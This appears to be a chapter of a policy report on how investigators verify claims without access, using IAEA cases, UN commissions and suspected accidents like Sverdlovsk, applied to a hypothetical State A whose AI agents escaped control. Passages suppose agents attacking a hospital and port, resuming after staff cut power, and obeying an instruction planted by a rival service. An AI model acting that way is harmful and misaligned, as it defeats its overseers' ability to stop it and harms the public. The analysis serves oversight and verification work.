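South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. Its pilot enrichment plant had run for years without outside monitoring, and the IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared everything the plant had made. Inspectors used the operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, then compared the result with the declaration. At first the two did not match. South Africa supplied more records and promised access anywhere and at any time, within reason. After reviewing the plant's history in detail, the agency judged in 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

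President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose that the bombs had existed until March 1993, some eighteen months after inspections began. Until then, the inspectors had been counting uranium without being officially told that it came from weapons. The agency then added weapons specialists to the team, who visited the former bomb factories and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. Officials had already destroyed many of the weapons documents, so the team relied on the surviving records and on interviews. Even with a willing government and two years of work, the team could conclude only that it had found no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete.

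### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and chemists dated the plutonium in them. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so that after t years

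americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1.

The ratio is about 5% after one year and 16% after three. A single operation should have left material of a single age, but the samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the plutonium also did not match those in the waste, so there had to be plutonium or waste that the inspectors had not seen.

The samples contradicted the declaration but could not show whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium. Waste could have helped inspectors estimate the amount, because its volume and composition depend on how much fuel a plant has processed. American satellite images showed two sites that looked like waste stores, and workers had covered one of them over. North Korea said both were military sites with no nuclear purpose.

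In February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, asked North Korea for a special inspection to gain access to waste sites. Routine inspections take place at declared facilities. A special inspection allows the agency to seek further information or visit other places when it considers what the state has provided inadequate. The agency had never before demanded one from an unwilling government. If a state refuses, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can call the access essential and urgent and report the matter to the UN Security Council, but nobody can force the state to let inspectors in. North Korea refused and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the matter to the Council three weeks later. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the inspectors never got the access they had asked for.

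North Korea's 2006 bomb test doesn't reveal how much plutonium it was hiding in 1992, since by 2006 it had separated far more from later fuel. The refusal worked in that sense, because the quantity inspectors most wanted to know could still only be estimated from intelligence.

### Syria before and after access

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The IAEA opened an inquiry in 2008 after it received information about the site, according to The National's *IAEA and Syria hail progress on resolving Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* recounts that Syria at first refused access. Syria allowed one visit in June 2008, but by then it had cleared the ruins and put up a new building in their place. Inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these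 came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely, and Syria refused further visits. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Assad government maintained the site had been a conventional military base.

The agency had only the particles, satellite images, pictures from governments, and what it could learn about the building's size and water supply. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

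Progress resumed in 2024, when inspectors took samples at three sites possibly linked to the reactor. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Arms Control Association, 2025) reports that these contained uranium from human activity. After Assad fell, the new government promised full access. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency about an undeclared site, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, Associated Press, 2026). Inspectors who went there in August had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026) reports that they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. That same month, they returned to Dair Alzour for the first time since 2008, according to *Syria grants IAEA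 access to Deir ez-Zor site* (Fayez and Dincel, 2026), and examined cooling equipment that excavation had uncovered.

Reporters who saw the agency's confidential report of 1 September described its verdict on the building slightly differently. Murphy first wrote that the report confirmed a reactor under construction, but a week later *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) gave the confirmed finding as "very likely" a reactor. Zappei (2026) quoted a more cautious phrase in the title *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*. The agency was firm about the breach, saying it was "able to establish" that the former authorities had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities. It makes sense that the agency was less certain about the building, because inspectors could put the fuel under seal, but Israel had destroyed the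 reactor building and Syria had removed most of it.

The new government had an interest in exposing its predecessor, as it did when it helped the OPCW with Kafr Zeita. That interest matters less here because 73 tonnes of uranium fuel behind a wall would be very hard to fake, while a witness can slant an account to please a new government. The find strongly supports the judgement that the agency made in 2011 with almost no access, but it came fifteen years later. The Board closed the case by consensus on 9 September and left some questions unexamined. AFP's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's suspected part in building the reactor. He described the design as very efficient for producing bomb material, but added that "intentions cannot be judged".

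### Iran, from inspections to lost stocks

In December 2015 the agency finished an inquiry into whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. It concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003, and had carried out some of it later. The agency found that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and it had no credible sign of any after 2009. The Board closed the file that month, which helped a nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers take effect. Iran's ambassador still cites the assessment in the country's defence. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) said that the US-sponsored draft resolution against Iran in September 2026 overlooked the assessment, which he called "selective amnesia". He is right that the Board closed the file, but the assessment does not clear Iran of past weapons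 work.

From 2019 the agency raised new questions about uranium traces at places that Iran had never declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, stated that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for evidence at three locations, and assessed that all three had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* makes clear that this finding concerned the old traces. The Board had not found that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in.

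The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in late June under a new law. Iran said it did so because the agency had failed to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo. Grossi told the Board in November that inspectors had since visited almost all the undamaged facilities around Tehran, but that Iran had sent no report on the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2025). War broke out again on 28 February 2026. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency expected inspections to resume because of a June memorandum between Washington and Tehran. According to Najafi, the United States broke the memorandum within three weeks.

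On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which both have a veto on the Council, voted against. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that by November the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

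The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% on the day the bombing began. At 60%, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the stock is still at one site, but it cannot confirm the amount. It knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day but never went, and according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any material.

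Najafi argues that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible" and that treaty law excuses a state from obligations it cannot perform. This is a good argument while bombs are falling, and the agency's own withdrawal supports it. The four Western powers that sponsored the September resolution reply that no technical obstacle remains and that inspectors have long been ready to return. The danger also does not explain why Iran has sent no written account of its uranium, since no inspector would have to enter a damaged tunnel to receive one. Iran answers that such information could guide the next strike. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, published by the partisan Iranian news agency ABNA, describes Tehran's fear that the United States has access to what inspectors learn. A government that expected another attack might keep the location of its uranium secret whether or not it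 meant to build a bomb.

### Iraq, where the inspectors were right

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after almost four years away. The United States claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing purchases of aluminium tubes, supposedly for enrichment centrifuges, and an alleged attempt to buy uranium from Niger. By 7 March 2003 the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably for rockets, that the documents on the Niger deal were not authentic, and that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He had asked for a few more months to finish the work.

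On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had consistently missed what Iraq was doing. The invasion began four days later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

Cheney's complaint about the agency's record had some basis, because inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s. But in 2003 they had far wider powers, and he gave no reason why those inspections should fail in the same way. The agency's mandate did not oblige governments to wait for its findings or respond to them. A rival of State A that had already decided to act could likewise dismiss a finding of no loss of control, especially if the investigators had missed something before.

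### What a refusal proves

The agency chooses its words carefully when it cannot verify something. According to the IAEA, Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that until Iran helped to settle the open questions, the agency would "not be in a position to provide assurance" that the programme was exclusively peaceful. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a blunter statement from September 2026 that the agency "could not verify the status" of the sites and their material.

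| Wording | Used of | What the agency commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 states in 2024 | It found no diversion and no sign of anything undeclared |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 states in 2024 that also had an Additional Protocol | It found no diversion, and is still checking for anything undeclared |
| "Very likely" a reactor | Syria, 2011 | A positive finding, short of certainty |
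| "Not be in a position to provide assurance" | Iran, June 2025 | Questions remain open, and it will not vouch for the programme |
| "Could not verify the status" | Iran, September 2026 | It does not know |

The IAEA is not accusing anyone of building a weapon when it uses the last two phrases. It uses similar language about countries that hardly anyone suspects. For example, some states with very little nuclear material have an old exemption from filing an initial report, and the IAEA says its ability to draw a sound annual conclusion about them is "significantly affected".

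A state can face legal consequences even when inspectors cannot establish whether it broke the rules. Najafi argues that the Board needs credible evidence of a breach before it can find non-compliance, and that the agency has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" in Iran. But the standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board report a state when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This puts much of the burden on the government. Without such a rule, any state could escape censure by refusing access to inspectors. However, the public may easily mistake a report that the agency could not verify compliance for a report that it found wrongdoing.

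How far a refusal should change an observer's mind depends on how often an innocent government would refuse too. Suppose an observer thinks there is one chance in four that a country is hiding a weapons programme. A guilty government would refuse inspectors nine times in ten, and an innocent one three times in ten. All these numbers are invented. After a refusal the chance of guilt is

(0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 50%.

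If the country has just been bombed and even an innocent government would refuse eight times in ten, the same refusal raises the chance that the government is hiding something only from 25% to about 27%. North Korea and Syria refused and were hiding something. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years and then kept them out from 1998 to 2002, although it had no nuclear programme left to hide. A refusal means that outsiders have not checked the government's claim, and it may breach a duty to let them in, but it does not show what, if anything, the government is hiding.

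### Intelligence from member states

In North Korea, Syria and Iran, governments that had their own disputes with the accused state helped show the IAEA where to look. American satellites photographed the North Korean waste sites. The United States gave the agency its information on Dair Alzour in 2008. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel passed material from it to the agency. Israel had also watched a Syrian store of nuclear material, which it called "Site 99", over the two years before the 2026 inspections, according to Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026).

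Critics object that relying on intelligence from governments compromises the agency's independence. A government can withhold evidence that helps the other side, and it may pass on forgeries. Information can also leak from inspectors to governments. Tehran's fear of this has a precedent, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used a separate UN inspection mission in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping.

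Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, answered the first part of this objection in October 2018, after Israel's prime minister publicly said that a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. Amano said that the agency took no information at face value and made its own assessment of everything it received from third parties by comparing it with other evidence. Inspectors sampled the Turquzabad site in early 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran had not declared. The Niger documents of 2003 are an even better example, because the agency tested that intelligence and rejected it. Its experts quickly found errors, such as the name of a minister who had left office years earlier.

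This reply works well when a tip leads to a place where inspectors can take a sample. It is weaker for alleged design work on paper, which may leave no particles. In 2011 the agency judged its information on Iran's weapons studies credible partly because the information came from more than ten member states and was consistent, but several governments can repeat a claim that began with one of them. Checking also cannot make up for tips that governments never send, and members tell the agency much less about their friends than about their enemies.

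### Material that runs short and files that do not

Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium from a store, the store holds a kilogram less than its records list, and good enough measurements will show the difference. Grossi said of the uranium in Syria that the IAEA wanted to know where it was at all times, "until the last gram".

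Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so an inspector who counted the declared copies before and after a theft would get the same number. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Making the copy doesn't require a reactor, and inspectors can't date it by radioactive decay. Nuclear work also leaves residue that is very hard to clean up, and inspectors at Dair Alzour found uranium particles after Syria had cleared the site. Overwriting the only drive that held an illicit copy of a model may leave no physical trace of it. Even if State A showed investigators every copy it knew about, they couldn't tell from the count whether the agents had made another.

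## UN commissions of inquiry working without entry

A UN commission of inquiry investigates alleged killings, torture or disappearances, often in a country whose government won't let it in. Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they find, but a commission usually has to rely on what witnesses tell it, and many of them have left the country. An inquiry into State A's AI systems might likewise have to start with a few engineers who got out and the files they took with them.

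### How a commission comes about

The UN Security Council, the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the High Commissioner for Human Rights have all created commissions of inquiry. Many others come from the Human Rights Council, which has 47 elected member states and no vetoes, so it could act on Syria when the Security Council could not. The High Commissioner's office (OHCHR) provides much of the staff and expertise. It had supported or sent out close to 50 commissions and missions by the time it published its handbook, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015).

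Most commissions have three or five members, since an odd number can always reach a majority. Members are usually unpaid, and before their appointment they must disclose political ties, financial interests and anything they have published on the subject. Investigators, lawyers and analysts work under them, joined where necessary by forensic doctors or weapons experts. The mandate sets the investigation's scope and deadline. In 2011 the Human Rights Council's deadline left its commission on Côte d'Ivoire about six weeks to investigate and write its report.

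A commission is not a court and cannot compel anyone to testify. According to OHCHR, only the commissions on Timor-Leste (2006) and Guinea (2009) had publicly named individual perpetrators. Others gave a confidential list of names to the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner, partly to protect witnesses and partly because the accused had not been tried.

### Testing testimony

Investigators interview witnesses in private and let them tell the story in their own words before asking specific questions. They ask how the witness knows each fact, to separate what they witnessed directly from what they heard from others. They may ask the same question in several ways. OHCHR warns them not to dismiss a witness merely for being inconsistent, because trauma as well as lying can make an account inconsistent.

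Investigators judge the reliability of a source separately from the truth of the account, since an honest person can be wrong. Ideally, two other independent sources confirm each piece of information. For a reliable first-hand witness, one other source may be enough, and it can be the investigator's own observation, such as seeing scars that fit a description of torture. Without such confirmation, investigators check whether the details fit what they know of the place, the alleged perpetrators and similar incidents. This method is the weakest, because accounts from witnesses who have heard one another's stories will also fit the pattern.

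Insiders have information that is unavailable to victims. The Libya commission interviewed detained senior officials of Muammar Gaddafi's government, who described the command structure of the security forces. But people who took part in the events may talk to shift attention away from themselves, so investigators need to confirm their accounts with other sources too.

A witness's consent has to be specific. Someone may agree to appear anonymously in a public report but not to let the commission pass the interview to a government. Leaving out the name may not protect the witness if details in the account identify them.

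Commissions also use videos, photographs and posts from the internet, any of which could be fake. The standard manual for such material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center. An investigator who finds a relevant page saves at least its address, its source code and a full image. Ideally the investigator also saves any embedded data, such as the time of upload, and records who collected the material and on which machine. Software then computes a hash, a short code derived from the entire contents of a file. Changing one pixel of a picture changes its hash, so anyone can later check that the file is the one the investigator saved. The original goes into storage with a log of everyone who handles it, and analysts work on copies.

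A hash cannot show that a video was genuine when the investigator found it. To establish that, investigators check who posted it and what else that account has posted, examine the file for signs of editing, and compare the content with the claimed place and date. They can rarely be sure they have the first copy, since people may have shared it in private messages before anyone posted it.

A system log that an engineer smuggled out of State A would be harder to check than a photo or video, because it has no skyline or shadows to compare with a map. The hash would show only that the log had not changed since the commission received it, and either the engineer or the government could have altered it before then. Investigators would have to compare it with records that neither the engineer nor the government controlled, such as the network logs of the hospital and the port.

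### North Korea, 2013–14

The Human Rights Council created its commission on North Korea on 21 March 2013 and asked it to investigate nine areas, including prison camps, torture and hunger. Michael Kirby, a former Australian judge, chaired the three-member commission. North Korea immediately said it would "totally reject and disregard" the resolution creating the commission, and it never answered the commission's requests for entry. China refused access to its border region, through which most North Koreans escape.

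The commission sought testimony from people who had already left North Korea. More than 80 witnesses and experts testified at its public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington. It also conducted more than 240 confidential interviews and received 80 written submissions. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014), the commission's greatest difficulty, apart from its lack of access to the country, was that most potential witnesses abroad were afraid to testify even in confidence, because they had relatives in North Korea and assumed that its agents were still watching them.

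The report came out in February 2014, eleven months after the resolution. The commission applied a "reasonable grounds" standard and found systematic, widespread and gross violations, many of which amounted to crimes against humanity arising from state policy. North Korea denied, for example, having political prison camps, but former guards, former prisoners and people who had lived nearby all described them, and satellite images showed that they were still in use. This evidence is strong because guards and prisoners have opposite reasons to lie, and the images don't depend on the testimony of either.

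North Korea called the witnesses liars and the inquiry a hostile plot. The commission had given the government chances to respond by inviting officials to the hearings, sending them its detailed findings for correction, and writing to Kim Jong-un. North Korea's case became stronger in January 2015, when Shin Dong-hyuk, the most famous public witness, admitted that parts of his life story were wrong, including when and where guards had tortured him. The government said that this discredited the whole report. Kirby replied that Shin was one witness among hundreds and that the findings did not depend on his testimony.

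Kirby was right about the camps, for which the commission had other evidence. But Shin had already told his story in a bestselling book, and the hearing gave it more authority without uncovering its errors. Escapees are also an unrepresentative sample. Most come from the provinces along the Chinese border, and their knowledge of the country dates from before they left.

### Syria, from 2011

The commission on Syria was set up in August 2011, five months into the uprising against Bashar al-Assad. Within three months it delivered its first report, based on interviews with 223 victims and witnesses. These included defectors from the army and security forces, some of whom said they had been ordered to fire on unarmed protesters. The commission concluded that the army and security forces had committed crimes against humanity. According to OHCHR, it used the same "reasonable grounds" standard as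 the North Korea commission.

Syria told the UN commission in 2011 that its own legal commission was investigating the events, and that it would consider cooperating once that body had finished. It let the UN commission's chair visit Damascus for talks in 2012 but did not let his investigators work in the country. When Syria accused the UN commission of bias, the commission responded mainly by investigating both sides. Its mandate mentioned only human rights law, but when the fighting became an internal armed conflict, it also began to apply the laws of war, which bind rebels as much as governments, and it reported crimes by armed groups too.

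The commission's investigators entered Syria after Assad fell in December 2024, thirteen years after the commission's first report. In former detention centres in Damascus, they found tiny isolation cells that matched what survivors and defectors had described for years. They also visited mass graves. People had already damaged or taken many of the prison records. The visits largely confirmed what the commission had learned about the prisons from outside the country.

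Entry made more difference to a new case. In March 2025 fighters killed some 1,400 people, mostly civilians, on Syria's coast, after Assad loyalists attacked the new government's forces. The commission visited the area soon afterward and interviewed more than 200 victims and witnesses. It reported that members of the government's forces, among others, had probably committed war crimes. Even with this access, it could say only that it had found no evidence of a government policy to carry out the attacks. Investigators would have to show something similar about State A, that the people in charge had not ordered the acts.

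### Georgia, 2008–09

In August 2008 Georgia and Russia fought a five-day war over South Ossetia, a region that had broken away from Georgia with Russian support. About 850 people died, and each government accused the other of starting the war. On 2 December the European Union set up its first fact-finding mission of this kind, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, who chose her own staff and methods. She reported on 30 September 2009.

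Unlike the two UN commissions, her mission could question all sides. It sent questionnaires to Moscow, Tbilisi and the authorities of the breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, and its members visited all of them. The mission's report, *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia* (IIFFMCG, 2009), includes the written replies complete and unaltered, so readers can compare the rival accounts. The main volume doesn't name a formal standard of proof. It uses phrases such as "sufficiently substantiated", so readers can't tell how much evidence the mission required.

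The mission found that open hostilities began with a massive Georgian artillery attack on Tskhinvali, the South Ossetian capital, on the night of 7 to 8 August. According to Civil.ge, a Georgian news site, Georgia argued that it had to act at 11:35 that night to counter a Russian invasion already under way. But the first reason it gave, through a Georgian general as the attack started, was to restore constitutional order in South Ossetia. The government later called his statement unauthorised.

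The mission did not consider Georgia's claim of a large Russian incursion before 8 August sufficiently substantiated. Georgia also said it was protecting villages from South Ossetian fire. The mission argued that even if this was true, shelling a town with rocket launchers for much of the night was neither necessary nor proportionate, a conclusion that does not depend on who fired first on the villages.

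The mission did not fully accept Russia's account either. Russia said that its first units entered South Ossetia and its air attacks began at 14:30 on 8 August. The mission found signs that some Russian troops other than peacekeepers were there earlier, and that the air attacks had begun that morning. It accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers if Georgian forces had attacked them, but it had no independent report to show whether they had. It found that much of Russia's later advance into Georgia went far beyond defence. It also rejected Russia's charge that Georgia had committed genocide. Russian officials first claimed about 2,000 civilian deaths in South Ossetia and later reduced the figure to 162.

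Both governments picked out the parts of the report that suited them. RFE/RL summarized it as accusing Georgia of starting the hostilities while dividing the blame for the conflict. The Caucasus specialist de Waal (2015), in *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report*, called it a "bold and mostly successful attempt to deal with recent history". Its main weakness is that the mission had no intelligence reports or spy satellite images, the records most likely to show whether Russian columns were coming through the mountain tunnel on 7 August. The mission had invited EU governments and the United States to provide whatever they had, but none shared satellite images of the tunnel, if they had any. The finding "not sufficiently substantiated" is therefore weaker than a finding that the claim was false.

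### Mandates that assume the answer

Governments under investigation often object that the Human Rights Council has decided the verdict in advance, and sometimes its resolutions support this objection. In 2006 the Council created a commission to examine only Israel's actions in the war in Lebanon. The members thought they could not understand Israel's conduct without looking at Hezbollah's, but decided that investigating Hezbollah's actions inside Israel would usurp the Council's powers. The problem comes up often enough that HPCR, a research programme at Harvard, included a table on one-sided mandates in its handbook for commissions.

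In January 2009 the Council again ordered an inquiry into violations by one party, this time Israel in Gaza. Before the work began, the Council's president widened the mandate to all violations connected with the operations in Gaza, and wrote this into the members' letters of appointment. The mission, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone, accused both Israel and Palestinian armed groups of war crimes. This is a fair reply to the charge that the original wording decided the result, but it did not persuade Israel, which refused to cooperate. The wider mandate also could not resolve doubts about the impartiality of one member, Christine Chinkin, who had signed a newspaper letter during the fighting that called Israel's bombardment a war crime.

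In 2011 Goldstone wrote that the report would have been different if he had known what he learned later, and he withdrew the suggestion that Israel had targeted civilians as a matter of policy. The other three members stood by the report. Goldstone blamed Israel's refusal to cooperate for the lack of evidence about why its soldiers had fired. So a biased mandate can also harm an accused state by giving its government a reason to withhold records that might clear it.

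A mandate's wording can be slanted even when only one party is involved. OHCHR advises that a mandate should not prejudge any aspect of the work, but the North Korea commission was told to investigate "the systematic, widespread and grave violations" there, which assumes that the violations occurred. The Council based its list of violations on a report by its own special rapporteur, Marzuki Darusman, who then sat on the commission and so helped to judge his own earlier work. The evidence was strong enough to outweigh these problems.

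A mandate "to investigate State A's loss of control" would likewise presuppose the finding. Governments could instead ask whether those responsible for the agents can reliably direct, constrain or stop them, and leave the commission free to find that they can. The mandate should also cover other governments' conduct, because an inquiry confined to State A could miss an instruction that a rival government's intelligence service had planted for the agents to read.

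### What engineers could say about State A

Suppose two engineers leave State A a week after the disruption begins. They could describe what no outside network log would record, such as what managers told the ministry, which shutdown steps staff tried, and what the agents did next. Investigators could check some of this. If both engineers say in separate interviews that staff cut power to a data hall at 03:10 and that the attack stopped for two minutes before resuming from other machines, the hospital's logs should show the gap.

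Engineers would give weaker evidence about orders than Syrian defectors could. A defector could testify that an officer told him to shoot, but an engineer can testify only that she knew of no order, and a covert service would have taken care to keep any order from her. She may also be hiding her own mistake. If she misconfigured the shutdown command, she could avoid blame by saying that nobody could have stopped the machine. Investigators would need to see the command itself, or hear from someone who had no part in writing it.

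Witnesses would also be scarce. By 2013 some 25,000 North Koreans had reached the South, and the commission could choose among them. Perhaps a few dozen people run State A's agents, so almost any detail precise enough to check could identify the person who gave it. Their information would also go out of date faster than testimony about prison camps, which stay in place for decades. State A might regain control of its agents before an engineer could reach the border.

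None of these witnesses could say with authority why the model acted as it did. Motives are hard to establish even for humans, and Tagliavini's mission rejected the genocide charge mainly because that crime requires proof of a specific intent. Engineers who train a model do not write its decisions, so their view of its reasons is expert opinion, and a commission should report it separately from what they saw. Investigators could question a copy of the model, but a copy that took no part in the attack has no memory of it. Loss of control, as the UN's scientific panel defines it, does not depend on the system's motive. A commission could therefore report that the staff had tried and failed to stop the agents, while saying that it did not know why the agents had attacked.

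## Suspected accidents inside a state: Sverdlovsk, Chernobyl and the origin of COVID-19

The OPCW's attribution team was looking for an attacker. After a suspected accident there may be no attacker, and investigators have to establish whether something dangerous escaped and where it came from. This is much closer to what the rival alleges about State A. The accused government's behaviour is also harder to interpret, because a government knows whether it ordered a chemical attack, but after a failure in a laboratory or data centre it may be hiding what happened or may not know. US intelligence agencies allowed for both possibilities with COVID-19. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), they judged in 2021 that Chinese officials had not known of the virus before the outbreak, and that Beijing was obstructive partly because it was itself unsure where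 an inquiry might lead.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Anthrax spores can infect people through the skin, the gut or the lungs. Soviet officials said people had eaten or handled meat from infected animals, while the United States said they had breathed in spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. If the United States was right, the Soviet Union might have been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which had come into force four years earlier.

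Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking to take independent scientists to Sverdlovsk, but got talks in Moscow instead. In 1988, two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin. Sixty-four of the patients with intestinal cases died, and none of the others did. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, recall that those of them who attended found the visitors' account plausible but thought it needed more evidence. That was a fair response to a coherent account from qualified doctors, but every fact in it came from the accused government. Meselson also wrote about the dispute in 1988, in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, for the Federation of American Scientists, whose report also included a call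 for both superpowers to open their biological defence facilities to each other's scientists.

The Soviet account began to lose credibility in 1990, when Sverdlovsk doctors questioned it in the Russian press. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. Yeltsin gave no details, and the head of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon said he doubted it, so the admission did not settle the question. Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, thirteen years after the outbreak.

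The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used other evidence. The government had compiled a list of 68 dead from KGB files to compensate their families. The team checked the names against gravestones and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. Russian pathologists had also kept notes and specimens from their autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that the autopsy material showed the victims had inhaled the spores, which contradicted the official account but did not identify the source.

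To find the source, the team mapped where 66 patients, whose homes and workplaces it knew, had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them fell in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five men who neither lived nor usually worked there had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the first patients fell ill on 4 April. The city's airport records showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the strip only on 2 April, and seldom did again that month. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

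Tainted meat would have made people ill wherever they bought it, and there is no reason those places would lie along a line. The Soviet account was partly true, since animals south of the city had died, probably because the same cloud reached them. Documents mention a sheep that had to be slaughtered on 28 March, before the cloud, but the team found no diagnosis of anthrax in any animal earlier than 5 April.

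Some of the evidence fitted less well. The last victim to die fell ill about six weeks after the release, although the accepted incubation period was two to six days. Experiments on monkeys helped here, because they had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. The team could not explain why no patient was younger than 24. The head of Yeltsin's committee objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to it. The team answered with a model of the cloud. Between 300 metres and 3 kilometres from the source, the dose along the centre line falls by a factor of 40, but the cloud also becomes about ten times as wide. The dose added up across its whole width therefore falls by a factor of only

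40 ÷ 10 = 4,

so a wider band of people would have breathed a weaker dose farther out.

The result was very strong evidence of the place and date of the release, and the Moscow Times quoted Meselson as calling it "definitive proof". But the team wrote that it still did not know what the military had been doing at the compound or what had caused the release. It estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. An inventory check of a large anthrax plant would be unlikely to detect such a small loss.

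According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machinery then ran for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* also attributes the release to a miscommunication about the filter. This account comes largely from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who emigrated in 1992 and had heard it from colleagues. It is plausible, but nobody outside Russia has been able to check it against the plant's records.

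### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. But other Swedish stations were recording the same fallout, the mixture of isotopes indicated a reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind had come from the south-east. When Swedish diplomats asked, Soviet officials said they had no information. Soviet television announced an accident that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

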